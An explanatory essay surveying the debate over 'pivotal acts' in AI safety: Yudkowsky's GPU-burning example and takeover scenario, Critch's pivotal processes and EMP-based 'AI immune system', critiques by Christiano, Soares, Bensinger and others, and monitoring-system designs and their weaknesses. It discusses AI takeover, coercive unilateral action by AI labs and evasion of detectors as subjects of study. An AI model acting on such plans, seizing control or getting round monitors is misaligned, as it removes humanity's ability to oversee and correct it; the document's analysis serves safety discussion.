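# The debate over pivotal acts in AI safety

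## Burning all GPUs: Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

In the debate over AI safety, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects by ending the danger that somebody builds an AI that kills everyone. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argued in 2022 that humanity needs such an act to survive. His usual example is burning every GPU in the world. GPUs are the computer chips that companies use to train and run most large AI models.

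The worry behind the idea is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "General intelligence" here means roughly whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected for that ability. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay on the groundwork of Yudkowsky's view, predicts that an AGI with scientific skills will vastly outperform people as soon as anyone can build it, or very soon after.

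Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to do this for an AI much more capable than its makers, and that a failure with such an AI would leave nobody alive to try again. In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form microscopic factories that don't need human help. The AI then kills everyone before anyone knows that a conflict has begun.

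One unaligned AGI anywhere would be enough to destroy humanity, so a company that aligned its own AI would not protect anyone from the next company's. A pivotal act is meant to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it.

### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, a page Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 for the online reference site Arbital, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term originally covered any event that settled the fate of the world, including an AI wiping out humanity. Another researcher rewrote the page in November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, because the wider definition made it impossible to answer ordinary questions such as how hard a pivotal act is. Destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so the answer depends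 heavily on whether destruction counts. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant only the good events. The bad ones are called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, because they are sure they can finish it. So the applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each link may hold, but the paper is one small influence among a great many on international relations, and it barely changes the chance of extinction. Arbital lists curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock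 market as events that fail the test for the same reason.

He also illustrates the threshold with a card game. A dealer draws from a deck containing a few aces, which stand for superintelligences (AIs far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything). Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the game continues until an ace turns up. A card that changes the aces still in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The pivotal card improves the odds of a red ace from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, while the desirable card improves them by about 4%.

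Efforts to guard the term's meaning have had mixed success. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that a delay can qualify, but only if somebody has a plan for using the extra time. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if a second project would make the world safe within those six years.

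### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June, is a long numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. His case for a pivotal act is in points 4 to 7 and has four premises.

1. Rivals catch up. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors can do it as well.
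2. Restraint by the strong only postpones this. If every leading actor held back, weaker ones with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power would get there in the end. The exception is a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth.
3. A weak AI stops nobody. Developers can make an AI safe by making it feeble (a sponge, Yudkowsky remarks, is very safe), and another lab will build the dangerous one six months later anyway.
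4. No use of an AI too weak to be dangerous would prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first to build AGI, while they are still few, must align an AI strong enough to kill everyone and use it to stop other builders. In a 2021 chat-server conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he estimated that the first builders would have three months to two years to do this in the best case, where they have the sense not to scale up their AGI immediately. MIRI published the transcript.

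Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that developers are not on course to meet even this low standard.

The argument would fail if AI development halted worldwide, because its second premise would no longer hold. In 2022 Yudkowsky did not expect such a halt, though he later came to support a treaty to bring one about.

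### A gauge of power

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as a stand-in for a pivotal act and says he does not advocate it, though readers often take it for a plan. In the version he gave Ngo, an AGI designs self-replicating machines of molecular size that spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. He considers this task needlessly hard to align, because machines that find chips all over the planet would have to cope with every complication of the real world without hurting anyone. He has an easier act in mind but does not name it, because it too lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in public and still get a hearing. Using GPUs as the example lets him tell anyone outraged by the idea that he has no intention of doing it.

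Yudkowsky uses the example of burning every GPU in the world to test alignment proposals. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would need, and asks whether a proposed method could align a system able to do it. He says many clever proposals fail this test immediately. Either the system they describe could never do something so large, or it could, but it is no longer obvious that the method would keep it safe.

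Because the act is secret, outsiders can't check whether it is really easier or whether it would work. One critic wrote that if the approach were sound, there ought to be at least one publicly described example that looked good, and that an outsider had to allow some probability that the people with a secret plan were fooling themselves. That criticism seems fair, but it counts against Yudkowsky's hope of a way out more than against his premises, which would be just as true if no pivotal act were possible.

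### Why there should be no weak pivotal act

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If some AI were too weak to be dangerous but still useful enough to end the danger, its builders could stop there and postpone the hardest part of alignment.

Yudkowsky argues that people either can already perform the act or need an AI to find something they could not have found themselves. If they can already perform it, he asks why they have not, and points out that other AI developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. If they need an AI that outthinks all those developers, the ability that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. He does not think developers can train an AI to have only the useful ability. Just as a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, a system with the skills to invent a way to stop every AI project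 on Earth could use them for much else.

Ngo pressed on the second half of the dilemma, asking whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems could save the world, it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He thought that a shallow system with a vast memory for patterns of proof might produce one safely, but no such offer exists. Arbital describes a similar case in which an AI may output only proofs in standard set theory, which a machine checks and then discards. This AI is about as safe as an AI can be, but nobody has thought of a theorem that would save anyone if we knew it was true.

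The claim that no weak pivotal act exists rests on a failed search and a reason to expect the search to fail. That is not a proof, and people have kept looking. LessWrong's index of posts under *Pivotal acts* includes one from April 2022 on what mathematical AIs might do, and a later one on whether bacteria that decompose metal would qualify. The first half of the dilemma is easier to challenge. "People could do it and have not" covers feats beyond human skill, but it also covers things that governments could do now if they agreed to, and Yudkowsky treats their lack of agreement as fixed.

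### Fifty researchers at ten thousand times the speed

In a milder example on Arbital, which involves no destruction, operators instruct an AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as accurate, very fast simulations. Yudkowsky stipulates that the AI can design the hardware but cannot model human minds in any detail, since an AI able to do so could also manipulate its operators. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

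In one calendar month, each researcher gets 10,000 months of thought, or about 830 years, and the fifty together get roughly 42,000 researcher-years. The time each researcher gets matters more than the total, because much research has to happen in sequence, with one result depending on another. Adding more ordinary researchers can't fit 830 years of sequential work into a month. Even three months, the shortest window that Yudkowsky gave Ngo, would give each researcher about 2,500 years.

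Uploading the researchers would not itself solve alignment. They might fail, and until they succeeded, other labs would still be free to build something fatal. Yudkowsky nevertheless counts the act as pivotal because it would give fifty people practically unlimited time to check their work, instead of leaving them to work at the same speed as everyone racing them. That would shift the odds from mostly bad outcomes to mostly good ones. The act also avoids the objection that it adds only a small input to a large pool, since these would be the only uploads in the world.

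But knowing how to align an AI does not stop other people from building one without bothering to align it. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, suggested that thousands of fast, uploaded copies of the best thinkers could monitor AGI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, with no mass destruction of property. Other commenters objected that dangerous AI may already exist by the time uploading works, because a computer that can run a human mind at great speed can also run an AI of at least that ability.

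### Who rebuilds the chip factories?

Taken literally, burning every GPU does not meet Yudkowsky's definition. Commenters on LessWrong made the point soon after the idea began to circulate, about melting GPUs and also about a cruder variant, bombing every chip factory. Governments would treat whoever did it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. A generation later everyone would be back where they started, or worse off, since better algorithms might by then let the surviving hardware run an AGI. (One of them replied that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would multiply the time for alignment research by five to twenty, and that he would happily call that pivotal.)

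Defenders of the idea conceded the point and expanded the proposed act. In their version, the machines would melt the GPU farms and then keep anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban. The machines would have to keep adapting for as long as the ban lasted, because chip designers would study how they recognise a GPU and design around it, or engineers would make do with ordinary processors. They would also have to survive the armed forces of every state that wanted its computers back. One critic concluded that any true pivotal act turns the AI team into a world government, and that an AI able to manage this safely is hardly easier to build than a fully aligned one.

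Yudkowsky accepted much of this. Machines able to find and melt GPUs anywhere could also melt other things, or credibly threaten to, so he did not think sustaining the act would be much harder than carrying it out. But he could not see how any team would get into that position in the real world, even with alignment solved, because he knew of no government or company owner who would knowingly go along with it. He called this a further, sociological problem, which he considered less hopeless than alignment but did not know how to solve.

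The objection is compatible with Yudkowsky's premises, but it means that the act alone would not be enough. Someone would also have to control the world's computing for years afterward.

### Christiano's many contributions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, answered Yudkowsky that same June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. He also agrees that keeping the world from building such AI would take a kind of coordination between states that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much weaker. But he rejects the conclusion that a single pivotal act is therefore necessary.

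Christiano lists several ways aligned AI could reduce the danger, none of which has to be pivotal by itself. It could advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise seize to grow explosively. He adds that the search for single pivotal acts produces unrealistic pictures of what AI companies ought to do. He separately objects that the power to carry out such an act would threaten every existing state.

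In the card deck, a card that moves the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% improves the odds by 4%. About 110 improvements of that size, multiplied together, take the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, so many small cards could achieve this without one big one. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly argued that engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence, and that heroic rescues sometimes work but contribute little to its safety. The reply was that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes, and that nobody had described a gentle path of small steps from 2022 to safety.

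That reply is right to ask for particulars, and the disagreement seems to depend mainly on two of them. One is the order in which AI gains its abilities. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, with people checking its work, since checking is usually much easier than inventing. Yudkowsky told Ngo that "solve alignment for us" is among the most dangerous requests possible, because it needs an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in detail. Smooth progress alone does not settle this, because danger could rise smoothly and still arrive before usefulness.

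The other crux is how much "free energy", meaning opportunities that a dangerous AI could exploit, a responsible AI could use up first. A responsible AI can find and patch software flaws, but it will not take over other people's computers or release self-replicating machines just to deny a worse AI those options. Where attack is easier than defence and no decent actor would attack first, the opportunity remains until someone reckless takes it. Christiano's view depends on there being few such opportunities.

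### The record of 2025 and 2026

Four years later, Yudkowsky looks right so far about rivals catching up. By December 2026, the best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, trailed the strongest public American models by months. The true gap is somewhat larger because the leading companies keep stronger models in-house, but nothing suggests it is much longer than the two years he allowed.

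Christiano's view of the shape of progress has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued at length about how suddenly AI would take off, and in 2022 Christiano still thought that Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp jumps was probably wrong. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress has been very fast, but it has passed through intermediate stages, each of which gave researchers something to study. This does not show what happens above human level, where Yudkowsky placed the danger.

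The definition was tested by chance in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved, with AI doing work that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. Yudkowsky had listed a proof of that theorem among the events that would not be pivotal, and the race to build AGI did continue afterward. Although the proof did not lead to a weak pivotal act, it shows that AI can go well beyond human reach in at least one science without a catastrophe, which Ngo had thought likely and Yudkowsky had been uneasy about.

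Although Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act, he said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

### Three questions

Yudkowsky says a decisive change is needed, and his strongest reason is that rivals do catch up. Christiano thinks that enough smaller changes could be sufficient. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that a decisive change is needed, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he objects only to having a single agent bring about the whole change.

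In 2022, Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act would require an AI, because people would already have carried it out if they could do it without one. This reasoning holds only as long as governments cannot agree to halt AI development.

Yudkowsky's argument gives less support than its reputation suggests to the idea that a single actor must carry out the pivotal act. His premises concern the first builders, "few or one", and they allow the few to act together or with the consent of others. The argument favours a lone actor only because he expects that no government would approve in time.

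## The AI immune system: Critch's case for spreading the work

Andrew Critch made his case in two posts in 2022. He published the first, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, on 19 April, almost seven weeks before Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He was responding to dozens of people in and around the effective altruism and rationalist communities who had told him that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. At least a dozen were serious. Some were joking, and he hoped to discourage jokes that outsiders might take for plans. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published on 17 June, he replied directly to "AGI Ruin".

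Critch defines "force" broadly, as anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. For example, a lab might hack into its rivals' computers and wipe their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their chips without hurting anyone. It might demonstrate a weapon and tell everyone else to shut down "or else". He also includes flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to get a competitor closed by legal means.

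### What the intention does to a lab

Critch argues that planning a pivotal act can do harm years before anyone carries it out, because a lab has to form around the plan. The lab must hire people who will at least tolerate treating the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions notice this and stop cooperating. Inside the lab, the feeling of "us against the world" weakens as the staff grows and people move between companies, and colleagues start to suspect newcomers who question the plan. If the lab eventually gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them, and a rash decision could cause the catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

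If rivals know that one lab means to shut them all down, they are in a winner-takes-all contest and will take more risks to keep some say over the future. They may also fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. In June, Critch added that an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and turn an AGI against the lab's own chief executive.

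Critch gives no historical cases to support these predictions about how organisations behave. The ones about hiring and mistrust seem plausible for any group with a plan like this. The one about racing is weaker because, as one commenter pointed out, AI companies already have more than enough reasons to race, so intending a pivotal act might add little. Another objection was that a lab with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk the lab into or out of a pivotal act, whatever the staff had believed beforehand. But this assumes the AGI is aligned, and a hasty team may be wrong about that.

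The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that it might be a bad idea to found the "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company". But he saw a difference if a team discovered that it could already stop every other project. The team would then know that AGI had arrived, that rivals were probably close behind, and that regulation was too weak, since it had not stopped the team. Alexander thought that such a team should perhaps act, and he suggested a norm that good people who stumble into this position do so. He did not think the norm would speed up the race, because bad actors would ignore any norm and good teams would be happy for another good team to get there first.

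This avoids much of the harm that Critch describes, since nobody has to recruit for the plan or spend years preparing it. It also makes the act harder, because destroying chips all over the world and preventing their replacement is a large operation that the team would have to improvise. Alexander's main worry was that a team might act without being sure of its AI, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased about this. Critch had already given one: people who have waited years to make a difference will want to believe the moment has come.

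### Showing the evidence to outsiders

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch rejects the argument that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. Its premises are that AGI is dangerous unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.

Critch accepts both premises, except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". He says the conclusion does not follow, because a lab that has an AGI does not have to use it directly against its rivals. Before it gets that far, the lab will probably develop other surprising abilities. The lab can demonstrate these to influential, neutral people who had not believed them possible or worrying. Those people can then help regulate AI.

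Critch is right as a matter of logic, because the premises imply that somebody has to stop the other projects but not who. His opponents mostly reply that nobody else will do it. One of them wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling this the United Nations' job is no use if you have no way to make the United Nations care.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrated this objection with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give pathogens new abilities, sometimes making them more dangerous. He pointed out that the world has plenty of ideas for regulating this research and has seen many frightening demonstrations, but still has not banned it. He considers this a much easier case than AI because everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to create one, whereas the central problems with AI are hard to notice. Another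 commenter replied that the comparison might mislead, because an AI that could visibly overthrow a government would threaten states themselves and give them a stronger motive to act. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though he still did not expect a ban.

Another commenter questioned the second premise, which Critch and Yudkowsky share. A safe AGI might protect people while other projects carried on, for example by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attackers, or helping rivals reach agreements. If so, nobody would need to shut those projects down. The commenter conceded that attack is often easier than defence and that careful projects might fall behind careless ones, so this approach depends on the safe project having and keeping a large lead.

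### Who should hold the off switch

Critch thinks humanity should develop tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. These tools could include non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP) devices that can be deployed quickly and widely to disable electronics. They would do much less damage than bombs.

Critch opposes AGI developers planning to build these tools themselves. Such a plan would bring all the harms of intending a pivotal act, and if an AGI carried out or even designed the attack, people would also have to worry that it was deceiving them. In his view, the job suits an institution with no AGI and no competitors to eliminate.

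Yudkowsky answered that having humanity develop such tools sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He said that if anyone managed it, he would give them credit and change how he spoke about pivotal acts. He suggested that anyone trying first get gain-of-function research banned, which he said should be far simpler.

### One outcome, two ways to reach it

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes what a shared effort might build. In Critch's "AI immune system", the whole internet becomes far more secure, including satellites and household devices, and a network of EMP emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch says the idea needs many more details and improvements. He asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that it would make the world safe, so that they can concentrate on how it comes about. (Vanessa Kosoy, another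 alignment researcher, has proposed "AI defense system" as an alternative term to "pivotal act". It has the advantage of leaving open who does the building.)

If one company used its AGI to rewrite the world's software and put emitters in every country, whether or not the governments agreed, that would be a pivotal act. Critch calls it a pivotal process if several software companies instead secure their own products, a few manufacturers design the emitters, and each state installs them on its own territory under its own laws. The same machines could end up in the same places, but no single institution would have carried out a pivotal act. In both cases, the resulting safer world is the pivotal outcome.

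Critch thinks a process is safer because it can change the world piece by piece instead of all at once. He also thinks it is more practical, because no single group would alarm others by preparing to transform the world, and no lab would need to hire people who, in Wentworth's phrase, think like "villains". He admits that the coordination problems are very difficult and does not predict that humanity will solve them. He takes Yudkowsky's claim in "AGI Ruin" that no weak pivotal act exists as a reason not to advocate that any one actor attempt a strong one.

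A commenter on the April post saw the choice as a matter of degree. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no political support, and someone with unlimited political power would need no advanced technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this framing.

Another commenter, however, thought that acts and processes could probably reach rather different outcomes. It is clear how one actor with an AGI might leave everyone else without the hardware to build another, but much less clear how a process could do so, and nobody in the discussion named one that would. In the emitter example, a process would not get emitters installed in a country that refused them, whereas the company with the AGI would install them anyway.

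### The monitoring behind the emitters

Yudkowsky responded to the immune system proposal by asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten every system to be provably unhackable, even through flaws in the chips. He asked who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether drones would kill political leaders who resisted. He called whoever was in charge a "world global dictatorship" and asked how anyone could be sure that it would stay friendly. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and he thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague.

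Yudkowsky is right about the monitoring. An emitter can shut down a rogue AI only after something has detected it, and detection requires monitoring computers in countries that may object. A process can put this monitoring under law and divide it among several authorities, which is better than one company doing it in secret. But if a country refuses, the participants must still either coerce it or tolerate a gap in the system.

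Two other commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* examined the engineering. One of them, who builds hardware and software systems for a living, believed that non-nuclear EMP devices still rely on chemical explosives. If so, the emitters would effectively be missiles with an unusual warhead, and a false alarm would launch one, possibly into another country.

The engineer was more hopeful about protecting the detectors from hackers, and sketched a design:

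1. Many separate computers share the work of inspecting internet traffic, so that an attacker cannot easily overload or target one of them.
2. If a computer finds something suspicious, it sends an encrypted alert in a fixed format to a central machine that has no connection to the wider internet.
3. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, to show that it is still working.
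4. A person reviews every alert before anything is shut down.

A hacker who took over one of these computers could send a false alert or suppress a true one, but could do little else. The engineer pointed out that the detection software would also fail to send an alert whenever it didn't recognise a rogue AI. If the software makes many mistakes, the system is useless even if nobody hacks it.

The other commenter thought that every kind of detector had a serious flaw. An imprecise one would shut down nearly every computer if it reacted quickly and miss rogue AIs if it reacted slowly. A precise detector that never changed would have to be right from the start, without any testing on the newest AIs. Regular updates would solve that problem, but they would let a rogue AI attack through the people and software that supply them. Neither commenter was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" meaningfully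 described anything a computer could look for.

### Whether to discuss pivotal acts at all

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. If people treat the whole subject as villainous, nobody will have thought carefully about what to do in that case. Bensinger wanted experts to debate specific plans in public, assign probabilities to them and prepare fallbacks.

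He also thought that Critch's claim about safety confused whether a policy is less likely to cause a disaster with whether it is less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked many tests. This reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a lab that renounces pivotal acts is itself less likely to destroy the world, but somebody else's AI may still do so. Bensinger feared that every extra participant in a process would slow the most careful projects, which he already expected to be behind.

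Much of the harm that Critch describes comes from labs planning pivotal acts, so researchers outside the labs could analyse these acts without causing most of it. They would still cause some, because many people move between outside research circles and the labs. One commenter also warned that open advocacy would make decision-makers less willing to trust the AI safety community. People disagreed about which proposals were stigmatised. Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment and complex systems, thought that people on LessWrong dismissed the gentler proposals, rather than pivotal acts, as unworkable.

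### Layers of defence

Kulveit also compared AI safety to safety at a nuclear power station, which has many layers of defence. He expected ordinary incentives to provide some of the pressure towards safety, since developers may find that aligned systems perform better, but he did not claim this would be enough. He complained that the definition of a pivotal act excludes gradual work, such as a programme with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year.

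Bensinger answered that rules of thumb about complex systems are too general to show whether AGI is an exception, and that if it is, "You just die if you over-rely on the heuristic." He argued that it might be, because the skills needed for different sciences overlap so much that it is easier to build an AI with some talent for physics, chemistry and biology than one that is excellent at physics and can never learn the others. Dangerous abilities might therefore arrive together, leaving little time to add layers of defence one by one. Kulveit suspected that such arguments came partly from a prior preference for sudden change, which Bensinger denied.

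Neither Bensinger nor Kulveit ruled out the other's approach. Bensinger put a 2–5% chance on pivotal processes being how the future is saved, if it is saved. Kulveit gave the same 2–5% to deliberately planned pivotal acts being the solution. They disagree almost completely about what is likely to work, but each thinks the other's approach has a large enough chance to be worth some effort.

Kulveit thought the disagreement came partly from how likely people consider a catastrophe to be. If you are nearly certain of one, a gamble looks attractive. Bensinger did not accept that a pivotal act was a gamble, and compared it to a specific key for a specific lock.

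### Comparing the two routes

Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems with aiming for a unilateral act without comparing it to the alternative. He believed that aiming for one makes success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after allowing for how others would react, and that this outweighs everything else. Critch replied that Wentworth was ignoring the consequences of the intention. That seems unfair, since Wentworth had said he was counting them and thought they were comparatively small.

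Wentworth compared the choice to deciding whether to release a harmless engineered virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. Getting official approval and distributing it would take at least a decade, during which a great many people would die, so he said one should obviously release it without waiting. But he stipulated that the virus works as described, and Critch worries about people who cannot be sure of that.

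Invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives if neither plan succeeds, and let *c* be the amount by which unilateral intentions reduce *s*, through racing, fear and botched attempts. Suppose the unilateral plan has a 5% chance of success and the shared plan 2%, and that success guarantees survival. The total chances of survival are:

- Unilateral: 5% + 95% × (*s* − *c*)
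- Shared: 2% + 98% × *s*

| | *s* | *c* | Unilateral plan | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful default | 50% | 10 points | 43% | 51% |
| Grim default | 2% | 1 point | about 6% | about 4% |

With the hopeful default, the unilateral plan is more than twice as likely to succeed as the shared plan, but it is still the worse choice because it puts so much at risk. With the grim default, there is so little to lose that even if unilateral intentions removed the whole 2% default chance of survival, the unilateral plan would still give a 5% chance, compared with about 4% for the shared plan.

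The size of *c* also matters. When *s* is 50%, the unilateral plan is better if *c* is below about 1.6 points, so someone who thinks Critch exaggerates the harms could favour it without being a pessimist. Wentworth's orders of magnitude matter less than they seem to. Even if the shared plan's chance of success were only 0.05%, a hundredth of the unilateral plan's, it would still be better in the hopeful case, by 50% to 43%.

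Much of the dispute therefore depends on how bad the outcome is likely to be without a pivotal act. Bensinger thinks the current course has a negligible chance of ending well, and if so, the harms Critch describes matter very little. For anyone who thinks humanity has an even chance without a pivotal act, those harms could be the most important consideration.

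## Acting first and handing over: whether one actor may hold such power

Anyone gloomy enough about the default to accept a unilateral pivotal act still has to explain what the people who carry it out do the next morning, when nobody can stop them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, gave his answer in October 2022. People kept asking him whether a small part of humanity should really get so much control over the future. He agreed that it should not, and proposed that the group act in two steps:

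1. It ends the acute risk period.
2. It passes the question of how to shape the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth, and it makes no lasting decisions before then.

Soares would rather have a competent worldwide collaboration take the first step. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job falls to whoever is on the spot, and he doubts that a committee would do it well. One reader went further and asked why breadth mattered at all, since humanity ended slavery, ended smallpox and landed on the moon without much that looked like a worldwide collaboration. (Smallpox is a poor example. The World Health Organization ran that campaign, with both Cold War superpowers behind it.)

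### Roman morals

Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. He thinks it would be a similar tragedy if any modern society, including his own, did the same. In his view, the group must not lock in the opinions of a company, a government or a nation, or even those of everyone alive today. This would also rule out a binding worldwide vote on every aspect of the future.

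Another reader thought the example proved nothing, because even if morality had changed at random for 2,000 years, it would look like steady progress to us. We judge the past by our own values, and the Romans would have judged the same changes differently. And if humanity debated philosophy carefully for a thousand years and concluded that eating babies was a great idea, most of us would say that the debate had gone wrong.

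The objection is right about the evidence, but most of the practical advice still holds, because people can want to keep the ability to correct mistakes without believing in a law of moral progress. The objection does show that "moral growth" needs a standard for telling growth from drift, which whoever sets up the process must supply.

Keeping the future open also means that it could contain torture, as someone else pointed out. This person most dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but lock in their own opinions about the good life. Soares has no answer to this problem. A group that strictly followed his advice would presumably have to refuse to press the button.

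### Can a handover be neutral?

The best-known candidate for the second step is Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and acts on that. Soares leaves it out of his main argument because he finds that many listeners hear it as one more political faction. But his confidence seems to rest on something like it. He thinks it shouldn't matter who is in the group if the group does its job properly, and he guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would give almost the same result as extrapolating everyone's.

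One critic called this plainly false, using another writer's analogy. Two moral theories can agree about every ordinary case and then diverge, as two train lines can share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region. The critic argued that an all-powerful AI takes everyone beyond the cases where the theories agree, and that no way of continuing from there is neutral. The critic did not think this was a disaster, only that people have to admit that choosing a procedure means acting on their own values.

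A defender of Soares replied that by not leaving "fingerprints" he meant only that the group should not favour its own present values over other people's, or over those that humanity would reach with better moral understanding. The defender expected people to converge on large questions such as slavery, and thought the universe had room for people to live in different ways where their tastes differ, such as in ice cream.

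This is the best answer available to Soares, and it answers the charge that any choice of process is self-serving. People can draft a constitution without making themselves kings, but they still decide a great deal. Before the process began, the group would have to settle whether to count animals and artificial minds, who gets a veto and how long the deliberation lasts. Soares says only that the problem "doesn't seem that tricky" and that there would be time to get it right.

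### What would hold the group to its promise

Christiano objects to an earlier step, when the group gets its power. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that in many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI lab gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to impose its will on everyone else, and then uses it for a fairly limited policy such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to fear it.

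Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. In his view, anyone who prefers this route to ordinary political persuasion needs extreme confidence about how governments work. He admits that a policy restricting computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts its chances well above the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

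One possible reply is that "pivotal act" covers two different feats: controlling the world forever, and stopping any other AGI from controlling it for the foreseeable future, which may be much easier. The owner of a device that could block dangerous training runs and do nothing else would not rule anybody. But nobody has described such a device, and Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines would not qualify.

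Soares proposes no mechanism to bind the group and relies instead on the character of its members. Solving alignment well enough to end the danger without killing everyone takes rare competence and sanity, and he thinks people with both tend to be willing to give up power. He adds that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current moral views, and that all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid doing so.

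Those are reasons to trust researchers, but researchers may not be the ones giving the orders. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd predicts that the first AGIs will probably just follow instructions. Such an AI looks easier to build than one with good values, and it lets its makers correct errors. It also suits the people in charge, who like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. If Herd is right, we could infer little about the character of the people controlling an AGI from the fact that it is aligned.

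Acting first and handing over power are also hard to separate. Somebody must keep enforcing the ban after the first day, and the group itself decides when the danger has passed. If it hands over its authority but keeps the means to enforce the ban, it gives up little power.

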